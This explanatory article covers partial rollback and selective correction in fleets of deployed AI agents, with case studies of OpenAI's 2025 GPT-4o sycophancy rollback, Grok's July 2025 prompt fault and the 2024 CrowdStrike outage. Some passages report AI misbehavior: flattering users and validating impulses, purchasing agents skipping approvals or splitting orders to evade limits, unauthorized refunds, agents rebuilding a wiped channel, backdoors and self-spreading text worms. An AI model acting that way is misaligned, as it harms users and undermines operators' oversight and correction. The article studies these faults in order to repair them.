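# Partial rollback and selective correction in fleets of deployed learning agents

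## What it means to roll back part of a fleet

Partial rollback means undoing a fault in one part of a large group of running AI agents while the rest keep working. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can edit a file, send an email or pay an invoice as well as write text. Companies run thousands of copies of such agents, and many continue to change after release because they keep notes, save procedures that worked, and supply data for the next round of training. Some of what they pick up is bad, and once a bad behavior is present in thousands of running agents, their operator has to work out whether it can be removed piece by piece or whether everything must stop.

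A *fleet* is a set of many deployed copies of a model, agent or machine that share an origin, an operator or a channel of communication. A taxi company's driverless cars are a fleet, and so are the copies of a chatbot. Each running member is an *instance*. A *rollback* returns something to an earlier saved version. *Selective correction* removes a bad behavior, or the influence that caused it, and keeps the rest of what the system has learned and done. *Global shutdown* stops every instance, or every use of a model, until someone has dealt with the fault.

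Rollback is the less precise of the two repairs because it discards everything since the saved version, both good and bad. *ChronoMem* (2026), which brings version control to agents' memories, aims to restore a state "as if the intervening interactions never occurred". A fleet that had spent three months learning its customers' habits since then would lose all of that learning. Selective correction keeps the rest of what the fleet learned, but it requires someone to identify what to remove.

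Shutdown doesn't require such knowledge, but O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, expect it to hurt users more than a targeted restriction would. It can break the applications that customers have built on a model, and in some industries the interruption could cause deaths. They also worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model as more products depend on it. An operator that can only respond by shutting a model down may therefore wait too long to do so.

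### Four senses of "partial"

The word "partial" covers four different operations, and the claim that a partial fix works can be true of one and false of another.

An operator may correct only some of the *instances*, such as the copies in one region or those that received a certain update. Ordinary software has supported this for years. For example, Elastic's *Bulk rollback agents* documents a command that returns many members of a fleet to their previous version in one request, though the "agents" there are conventional programs, not AI. Correcting some instances is enough only if the others are free of the fault.

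A rollback can also keep every instance in service and remove one *behavior* from all of them. The tools for this include further training, filters on the model's output, and methods that try to erase a concept from inside the model. O'Brien and colleagues caution that training on human ratings steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove its ability to produce them, so a behavior can stop appearing while the model remains capable of it.

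A rollback can also target some of the *contributions to training*. If the model learned a bad behavior from one customer's feedback or one malicious participant's data, the operator can try to remove that influence and keep everyone else's.

Finally, the operator can leave the model as it is and restrict how it is used, by capping the number of requests per hour, banning high-stakes applications or cutting off certain tools. O'Brien and colleagues work through two hypothetical cases. In the first, a company raises its hourly limit, users build autonomous agents on the model, and some of those agents are used in a political destabilization campaign. The company restores the limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services, which is enough while it finds those responsible. In the second, attackers use a leaked rival model to craft inputs that get past the company's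 filters. The company considers keeping access open for pre-approved customers, but concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and withdraws the model altogether. The cases differ in whether limiting access to approved customers would keep out the people causing the harm.

### How a behavior gets into a model

A language model consists mostly of *weights*, billions of numbers that determine which word it produces next. Training starts from random weights. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right continuation more likely. After very many such steps, the model writes fluently.

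OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the second stage of training, which shapes the model's conduct. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals can include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Nobody writes rules into the model during this process. What it learns is spread across a great many numbers, so engineers cannot remove a behavior by deleting a line.

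A developer releases a model by loading the same weights onto many servers, so instances behave differently mostly because they have different text in front of them. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) uses the notation P(X | θ, C) for the probability distribution of an output X, where θ is the weights and C is the context, meaning the instructions, retrieved notes and tool results that the model reads before it answers. A change to θ reaches every instance that runs on those weights, while a change to C reaches only the instances whose context someone edits. Agents can learn through either kind of change, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning to include updates to the stored state around the model, to its parameters, or to both.

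*Federated learning* trains one shared model on data that never leave their owners. A central server sends the current weights to many devices, called clients. Each client trains the model a little on its own data and sends back only the resulting change. The server combines these changes into a new shared model and repeats the process. This protects privacy, but the server has no access to the data behind a suspicious change.

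That makes *poisoning* possible, in which an attacker corrupts a model through malicious training data or malicious updates. The attacker may want the model to perform badly in general, or may plant a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A purchasing agent with a backdoor might follow every rule until an invoice contains a particular string of characters, so tests without that string would not reveal the backdoor.

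*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data, or a chosen ability, from a trained model. The straightforward method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data in question. Retraining a large model is very expensive, so unlearning methods aim for a similar result at lower cost.

### Five layers, and one assistant that skips approvals

Suppose a company gives each of its 3,000 buyers a copy of a purchasing assistant. Orders above $5,000 need a manager's approval, which takes about a day. Occasionally an assistant places one of these orders without approval, the goods arrive sooner, and the buyer clicks thumbs-up. After a few months, skipping approvals has become normal, even though no attacker was involved.

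The assistant is invented, but experiments have produced similar behavior. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a customer-service agent that learns to associate refunds with good feedback and starts offering them to people who never asked. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports unauthorized refunds, again by agents that learn from a growing memory of past successes.

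Shao and colleagues divide an agent into model, memory, tools and workflow, and *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) gives a similar list. In Shao and colleagues' formal description, the agent's experience and the feedback on it can change one or more of these parts after each task, so a single bad lesson may end up in more than one place. Both lists cover only the agent itself, but a purchasing assistant also leaves traces outside it. If we count those traces and group tools and workflow with the other settings, such a habit may sit in any of five layers: weights, configuration, memory, shared environment and outside effects.

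One part the developer can roll back is the *weights*. The developer has pooled the thumbs-up clicks of all 3,000 buyers into a training round, and now even a new instance with an empty memory tends to skip approvals. Returning to the previous weights removes that tendency, along with anything useful the same round taught. It doesn't remove the notes, shortcuts and shared files that the assistants have made in the meantime, or the record of the buyers' clicks. If the developer uses those clicks in the next round, the habit will probably come back.

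The *configuration* is the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads first), the tools, the permissions and the surrounding software. Suppose one assistant wrote a quick-order tool that calls the payment system directly, and the company installed it on every assistant because it was fast. Restoring last month's configuration removes the tool. The company can do better by changing the permissions so that large payments require an approval code. This blocks the act without changing the model's inclination, so an assistant that still expects praise for speed may split a $9,000 order into two of $4,500.

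Going back to an old configuration also takes preparation. The recovery package in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes the earlier prompt, tool versions, routing settings and information on whether the old software can still read the new memory. DigitalOcean's *How to Rollback to a Previous Version of Agents* warns that customers cannot return to a version if they have deleted the knowledge bases it used.

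*Memory* holds what an instance has written down for itself. Suppose one buyer's assistant has noted that rush orders go through without approval and that the buyer was pleased. If the company has restored only the old weights, θ is clean but C still contains the lesson, so the assistant reads its note and skips the approval. Wiping the whole memory would fix this but would also delete the delivery addresses and the list of reliable suppliers. Deleting only the note would preserve that information, but the note's content may remain elsewhere. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) lists raw logs, summaries, search indexes, cached prompts, shared memories and saved skills as places where a supposedly forgotten fact may survive. Deletion has to reach all of these copies. Unlearning methods offer little help because most work on weights, not on the external stores where agents keep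 their notes.

The *shared environment* is everything that more than one instance can read and change, such as folders, databases and message channels. An assistant has saved an order form in a shared folder with the approval field already filled in as "not required". If the company restores all 3,000 instances but not the folder, the first assistant to open that form picks up the habit again. This is *reinfection*, the return of a behavior to a corrected instance from another instance or from a shared store. Cleaning only the folder also fails, because uncorrected assistants can save the form again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a similar case from July 2026, in which agents rebuilt an improvised message board that a repair had wiped. An operator restoring the environment must also consider the agents working in it, because an assistant whose context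 refers to a file that the restoration has removed will work from false premises. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agents' state, treats consistency between agents and their environment as a requirement.

The last things to deal with are the *outside effects*. The assistants have placed orders, money has left the account, and some of the goods are in transit. Restoring a saved version of the assistant reverses none of this. The company needs a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets one it cannot undo, such as returning the goods and asking for a refund. How well this works depends on the action being offset. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that banks can already void fraudulent transactions, whereas nothing undoes a physical injury caused by a robot. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) stress in *Can You Undo It?* that the right to take an action does not indicate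 whether it can be reversed. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying the irreversible actions before a changed agent goes into service, and putting stricter controls on them.

To cancel the improper orders, the company must first identify them, which requires a record linking each order to the note, tool or model version behind it. Ding and colleagues argue that the agent has to create this link when it acts. Without it, the company may have to either review every order or let the improper ones stand. If the company cancels all the improper orders but changes nothing else, the assistants will place new ones.

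### How a behavior spreads

Reverting one layer fails so often in this example because the layers feed one another. Between instances, a behavior can travel by four routes.

A change spreads through a fleet fastest when the operator pushes it from the center. The operator changes the weights or the configuration once, and every instance that receives the change behaves differently within hours or days. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT markedly more flattering for users everywhere. The operator can send out a repair the same way, and its release records should list which instances received which changes.

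Pooled training is slower and harder to trace. Data from some instances are used to update the shared weights, and everyone receives the updated model in the next release, including buyers whose own assistants never skipped an approval. Federated learning works this way by design, so one poisoned client can influence the model that all the others receive.

Agents pass messages and files to each other without the developer's involvement. These can carry bad advice written in good faith, like the order form in the shared folder, or content designed to spread. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* discusses worms made of text or images that hijack an agent and make it send them to others. It suggests that whoever runs the channel could unsend them. The difficulty is that the company that deploys one agent does not see what that agent's messages do to somebody else's agent. Ding and colleagues add that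 agents tend to trust a shared store, so corrupt content can move through it faster than checks on individual agents can contain it.

The remaining route is training one model on another's output. Developers do this routinely, as OpenAI's mention of ideal responses from "existing models" indicates. If the purchasing assistant's transcripts serve as examples for a new, cheaper assistant, the new one may also learn to skip approvals. The new assistant has its own weights, so rolling back the first model does not change it, and it may belong to another company.

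### Five questions for every case

A withdrawn chatbot update and a grounded fleet of taxis have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable.

1. What did the operator revert? The answer names one or more of the five layers, and says whether the reversal covered some instances, some behaviors, some contributions to training or some circumstances of use.
2. How did the operator identify the affected part? Release records, a statistical detector and a pile of customer complaints differ a good deal in how much they miss.
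3. What survived? This includes the useful learning that the correction spared and the remnants of the bad behavior that it failed to reach.
4. What did the correction cost? Computing time and staff hours count, and so do lost service and any good learning that went out with the bad.
5. Did the behavior return? If it did, the route matters, and if it did not, it matters how long anyone kept looking.

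## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, and OpenAI updated it repeatedly under the same name. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then explained in some detail how it had made the mistake and repaired it.

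### From release to rollback

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. In the release note, which BGR reproduced, OpenAI described "subtle changes to the way it responds", but users found the changes more noticeable than that. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, mentions someone who jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the plan had potential. More seriously, OpenAI says the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

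OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first, shorter explanation.

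### Why OpenAI replaced the whole model

OpenAI tests many small adjustments to its training separately, then combines the promising ones into a single updated model. The April update included better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

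A simplified calculation shows how two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose training scores each response by R = (1 − a)P + aT, where P is the main reward, T is the user's predicted reaction, and a is the weight given to that reaction. A candid answer to a bad business plan gets P = 0.8 and T = 0.4, and a flattering answer gets P = 0.5 and T = 0.9. The candid answer scores higher as long as a is below 0.375. Suppose a starts at 0 and two adjustments each add 0.2. With either adjustment alone, the candid answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58. With both, a is 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.66 to the candid answer's 0.64, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own.

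In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the clicks and that the reward from this model was too easy to satisfy. He writes that when reinforcement learning has several rewards, it optimizes the simplest one.

The teams that examined the update similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. They could not simply remove the influence of users' clicks, which had affected the same parameters as the fresher data and everything else in the update. Removing it properly would have meant training again without the clicks and testing the result, while the flattering model stayed in service unless OpenAI replaced it with something else. OpenAI also wasn't certain of the cause, and on 2 May, days after the rollback, it still called its explanation an early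 assessment. The previous version was already trained and had run at full scale, but by going back to it OpenAI lost whatever the April update had done well, which according to the release note included better problem-solving in science and mathematics.

### How the update passed its tests

Before releasing the update to the public, OpenAI ran automated tests on stored questions, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model, and an A/B test. An A/B test gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people on the old one.

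The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while flattery harms people who have no bad intentions.

The A/B test missed the problem and counted in the update's favor. According to four employees, users preferred the new version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, so the test partly judged the model by the same signal that had helped cause the problem. A larger test would have shown the same approval with more statistical confidence. Staged rollout, which releases an update to a small group first, also catches a fault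 early only if someone is measuring it while the group is still small.

Some of the staff who had talked to the model felt that it was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, a decision it later called wrong. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI states that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over bad behavior even when A/B test results are good.

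### The prompt change and the version change

The Sunday repair changed the model's configuration but not its weights. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared the system prompts from before and after. The old prompt instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one instructed it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee first said that the old prompt had caused the problem and described the new one as an antidote. OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase was not the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap until the older model was back.

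A prompt can help with a fault it did not cause, but the model is still inclined to flatter, and the instruction has to outweigh that inclination in every answer. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder (2025), argued that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, prompting cannot simply switch the trait off. OpenAI said the prompt would reduce much of the harm quickly, but it gave no measurements. It replaced the model the next day, which suggests that it thought the prompt was insufficient.

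OpenAI moved all GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT back to the earlier model's weights, but users' conversations and memories stayed as they were. Lambert describes ChatGPT's memory as including stored facts about the user, custom instructions and a search over old conversations. A user who had been told over the weekend that a business plan was brilliant could therefore bring some of that praise into a conversation with the restored model. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither of its two explanations describes any attempt to clean up memories or conversations from those days.

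Restoring the older weights also could not help people who had already acted on the chatbot's encouragement. Lambert puts the episode at about three and a half days, which is short for a software fault but long enough for someone to make a decision such as quitting a job.

### The version that OpenAI restored

The version OpenAI restored, called GG internally, dated from late March 2025 and was also sycophantic. *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (Live Science, 2025) quotes a post from 27 April, before the rollback, in which chief executive Sam Altman complained that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too flattering and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of the updates he meant. OpenAI did not go back further because an older version would have lacked GG's gains in mathematics, science and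 coding.

So the company removed the worst of the behavior and knowingly kept some of the rest. There is little public evidence of how much remained. After the rollback, a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god. It allowed that she might be one metaphorically, but added that no evidence supported the literal claim. That is better than flattery, but a single answer is weak evidence of how the model behaved in general. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked what sycophancy tests would have shown if the company had run them.

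Others think the rollback clearly failed to fix the model. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an opinion piece that its author admits writing in an afternoon, blames GPT-4o for psychotic episodes and suicides both before and after the rollback. Reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries partly supports this. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died, and they describe the chatbot as a yes-man for some users throughout the spring and summer. The count gives no rate and doesn't separate model versions, so it can't be used to calculate how much the rollback helped. But they also report that in March, weeks before HH existed, Altman had received puzzling emails from people enthralled by the chatbot, which shows that the trouble began before the update OpenAI withdrew.

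GPT-5, a new model released in August, was a clearer improvement. It validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The commercial pressure that had favored HH continued. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

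### What it cost to remove GPT-4o

The April rollback left users with a model they knew, but in August 2025 OpenAI took GPT-4o away from most of them when it launched GPT-5. Within days it brought the model back as an option for paying customers. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from the nine days around the change. About 13% described dependence on the model for work or other practical purposes, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person who had used it as a partner in a creative business called its disappearance without notice "a huge blow to business". Many objected most to having had no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had joined a protest, so they show what kinds of loss people felt but are weak evidence of how common those losses were.

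The fault itself may have caused some of that attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of several GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, correcting such a model will get harder the longer a company waits.

In September OpenAI made a narrower change that let ChatGPT switch to GPT-5 or a slower reasoning model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This kept GPT-4o available for creative work but withheld it where OpenAI saw more risk, so people who valued it for emotional conversation lost it in those conversations. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the same movement up to March 2026 and found that users objected to changes in the model's behavior while it was in service as well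 as to its removal.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, according to OpenAI's retirement notice (2026). If that is a share of the 800 million weekly users whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention, it is about 800,000 people. OpenAI argued that it had used feedback from GPT-4o's users to make the newer models warmer and more customizable. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page (2026).

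GPT-4o lasted longer in the API, which software developers use to reach the models. According to OpenAI's schedule, the two remaining dated versions of the main model, both from 2024, are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, along with the variants that customers have fine-tuned from them. The later version that people used in ChatGPT was available only under a label that OpenAI removed in February 2026, and Wu notes that the company never published an unchanging copy. Outside researchers no longer have public access to the restored model to measure how sycophantic it was. Some users are still asking for the weights. In October 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 described a proposal that OpenAI release them as an archive, without the training data or methods (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026).

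### Grok's July 2025 fault

A fault caused by instruction text needs a different repair, as a case at another company shows. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed this to a change in the code that feeds instructions to the chatbot, and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

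Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update brought back a set of discarded instructions, which were live for 16 hours before xAI paused the chatbot. Engineers looked for the cause by running ablations, removing parts of the instructions and observing how the behavior changed. They attributed the behavior to three passages. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok matched the tone of threads full of hate speech. xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

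OpenAI had no equivalent of those ablations. Deleting a sentence from a prompt and retesting takes minutes, but testing GPT-4o's update without one of its rewards would have required another training run.

But xAI's experiments establish less than xAI claims. They show that the behavior depended on certain instructions, but they don't rule out that it also depended on the model. Instructions to be engaging and match the tone of a thread don't contain praise for Hitler, so the model's weights must have made that response possible. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that training probably played a part. Czopek also points to an instruction telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, which xAI had added openly over the 4 July weekend, days before the code change that it blames.

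Repairing the instructions did not remove what Grok had already posted. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that xAI had to delete those posts separately and announced that it would block hate speech before Grok posted it. The episode had also become a widespread meme. The new Grok 4 model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the meme in which it called itself MechaHitler. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of 15 July, a week after the original posts. This is reinfection through a shared environment, the web, that no developer can restore, and xAI responded by adjusting the prompts again.

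Prompts are also easy to break again after they are fixed. When Grok engaged in Holocaust denial in an earlier fault in May, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change the prompts without review. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator Hickenlooper's office published, lawmakers asked which checks the company had put in place.

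## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 and staged software releases

OpenAI and xAI run their chatbots on servers they control, so each could replace a faulty version for everyone at once. Many software companies can't, because their programs run on customers' machines. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to millions of such machines. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that already had it kept crashing, and repairing them took days.

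CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each customer's computer to watch for attacks. The sensor contains machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the faulty file as configuration data, separate from those models, so the fault did not involve learning. This makes the case simpler than GPT-4o's. The fault was in a single numbered file, and customers lost almost nothing by deleting it.

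### The missing twenty-first value

CrowdStrike occasionally releases a new version of its sensor program, and between releases it sends the sensors small files of patterns that describe suspicious activity. Version 7.11, released in February 2024, introduced patterns for attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Each of these patterns had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with the fields.

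CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how this mismatch went unnoticed for almost five months. In the tests, and in the first four patterns that customers received, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a pattern with a real condition in that field. Its checking program had approved the file because the program was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, read past the end of the list in memory and crashed.

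Windows crashed along with the sensor because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. When an ordinary program crashes, the rest of the computer usually keeps working, but kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application", according to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024).

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, an average of about 109,000 for each minute before it was withdrawn. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organizations that run critical services.

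### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

The withdrawal protected machines that came online after 05:27. It helped machines that already had the file much less. The sensor saves its pattern files to disk, and its driver loads early in startup to catch malware that also starts early. An affected machine would therefore crash, restart, load the same file and crash again, often before it could download the correction.

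Someone then had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted with BitLocker, Windows' built-in encryption, that person usually also needed a recovery key, which Microsoft's *Recovery options in Windows* lists as a requirement for most repairs of this kind. Microsoft published instructions and scripts, and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. If half of the machines needed 15 minutes of hands-on work each, the total would exceed a million hours. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and nobody has published a full count.

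Customers got many systems running again within hours, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). By the evening of 29 July, about 99% as many Windows sensors were online as before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the fleet was close to normal. The repair had taken almost 11 days, about 200 times as long as the faulty file had been available.

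The sensor still had the fault after CrowdStrike withdrew the file. Every copy from version 7.11 onward would have crashed again on the next pattern with anything other than a wildcard in the 21st field. CrowdStrike changed its checking program to accept only wildcards in that field. It then prepared a fix for all the affected versions, which supplied the missing value and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it.

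### Releasing to a few machines first

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages. Its own staff got them first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The pattern files skipped these stages, so a customer that had kept an older sensor still received new patterns immediately. CrowdStrike did this because the patterns are meant to counter new attacks, and customers are exposed to those attacks while a pattern is being tested.

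Hilton (2017) writes in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that Google's reliability engineers assume every new release may contain bugs. Their usual precaution is a *canary*, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as the part of a service that receives a change for a limited time, while the rest serves as the *control*. If a new version that fails on 20% of requests handles all the traffic, 20% of all requests fail. If it handles only 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%.

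That 1% may look like ordinary noise, so engineers have to monitor the two groups separately to see 20% failures in the canary and almost none in the control. Software can make this comparison continuously, and pause the release and roll it back if the canary's error rate moves too far from the control's. *Canary Analysis* (2018) explains that Google's automated system tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, so it can miss a fault that affects both, for example when the canary corrupts a database they share. Google therefore advises checking the service against fixed targets too. The purchasing assistants' shared folder would cause the same problem as the shared database, because an order form saved by an assistant in the canary could change how the control group behaves.

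A *feature flag* is a switch that turns one function of a program on or off without installing a new version. A company can ship new code switched off, turn it on for 1% of users, and turn off just that function if it fails. Feature flags are the closest ordinary software gets to selective correction, but they work only if developers have kept the new code separate and the old code working. OpenAI had no comparable switch to turn off the influence of users' clicks on GPT-4o.

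Companies can also keep two complete versions of a service side by side, an arrangement called blue/green deployment. One serves users while the other holds the new release. Engineers switch traffic to the new version, and if it fails, they can quickly switch it back. This requires roughly twice the computing resources. Google also warns against judging a release only by comparing the service before and after a full switch, because people may use the service differently on a Monday than on a Sunday.

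### How large the first group must be

If a fault shows on a share p of machines, the probability that none of n independent, randomly chosen machines shows it is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault on one machine in a thousand, a first group of 3,000 has a 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%, chance of including a machine that shows it. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires about 3/p machines.

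| Size of first group | Fault on 1 machine in 100 | Fault on 1 in 1,000 | Fault on 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% |

CrowdStrike would have needed far fewer machines. The sensor failed the next time Windows notified it of activity on one of these channels, so p was probably close to 1. Even if only half the machines had crashed, a first group of ten would have had a 99.9% chance of revealing the fault.

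The n in the formula counts only machines that run the change being tested. When CrowdStrike released the faulty pattern, it relied partly on the fact that the four earlier patterns had run on customers' machines without trouble. None of those had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that the field worked. The test group must also resemble the fleet. If a fault affects only an old version of Windows and the company tests on its own new laptops, p is zero in the test group, however large the group is.

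A high percentage in the table can also mislead because it is only the probability that the fault occurs in the first group, where it may go unnoticed. A wrong total on an invoice is harder to notice than a crash unless someone checks totals, and GPT-4o's user trial measured approval, which was a poor way to detect flattery. A fault can be hard to detect even when engineers measure the right thing. Suppose 0.2% of machines crash on any given day for unrelated reasons. A group of 3,000 will have about six crashes a day without the fault and nine with it, but chance alone produces nine or more on about 15% of ordinary days, so an engineer who halted every release at nine crashes would halt many good ones.

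The simple calculation also overestimates the chance of catching a fault that takes time to appear. Suppose a fault appears on one machine in a thousand over a month, spread evenly across the days. In a one-day trial, p is only about 0.00003, so 3,000 machines have about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, rather than the 95% given by the simple calculation. If the fault is a slow memory leak that crashes a machine on its tenth day, a one-day trial will miss it however many machines are included. Google recommends that a trial last at least as long as one complete unit of work. For a purchasing assistant, that might mean waiting until the goods have arrived and someone has checked them against the invoice.

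Security updates leave little time for such trials. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Rethinking Windows management for modern IT* said that AI was changing how quickly attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities. Microsoft has cut its default deadline for installing Windows security updates to one day, and it classes a device as current only if the device has the latest update within three days of release. Companies can still defer or pause an update, but if a fault takes a week to appear, the faulty update will usually be on most of their machines by then.

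### When the old version cannot read the new data

Reinstalling an old version of a program works only if that version can still use the current data. Suppose a shop's software stores each customer's address as one line of text. A new version splits the address into street, city and postcode, and deletes the original line. Two days later the shop discovers that the new version miscalculates tax. It reinstalls the old version, which can't print shipping labels because the line it needs is gone. Restoring the database from before the update would bring the line back, but the shop would lose its record of two days' orders, even though the parcels would still be on their way to customers.

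Developers can avoid this by spreading the change over several releases. One release adds the new fields and writes every address in both forms. A later one starts reading the new fields. A final release deletes the old line, but only once the developers are confident that they won't go back. Until then the previous version can still read the data, though some of it is stored twice and the change takes longer. The same method would work for an agent whose new version reorganizes its notes, but the developers have to plan it before anything goes wrong.

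If they haven't, it may be better to *roll forward*, which means releasing a corrected new version instead of returning to the old one. The shop would release a version that fixes the tax calculation and keeps the new address fields. Rolling forward is normally slower, since engineers have to find the fault, write the correction and release it while users are still suffering from the fault. Google uses this situation as an example of a service that can't roll back, and concludes that this will almost certainly prolong the harm. A correction written in a hurry may also contain a new fault. Rolling back is therefore the sensible default when a recent version is known to work and can read the current data.

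Rolling forward makes more sense if the old version has a security hole that attackers are already using, or if the fault is older than any version the company is willing to restore. The second condition applied to CrowdStrike's sensor. The mismatch had been there since version 7.11 in February, and going back to an earlier version would have removed five months of improvements, including the ability to detect attacks through named pipes. CrowdStrike therefore rolled back the file but fixed the program with a new release.

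### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

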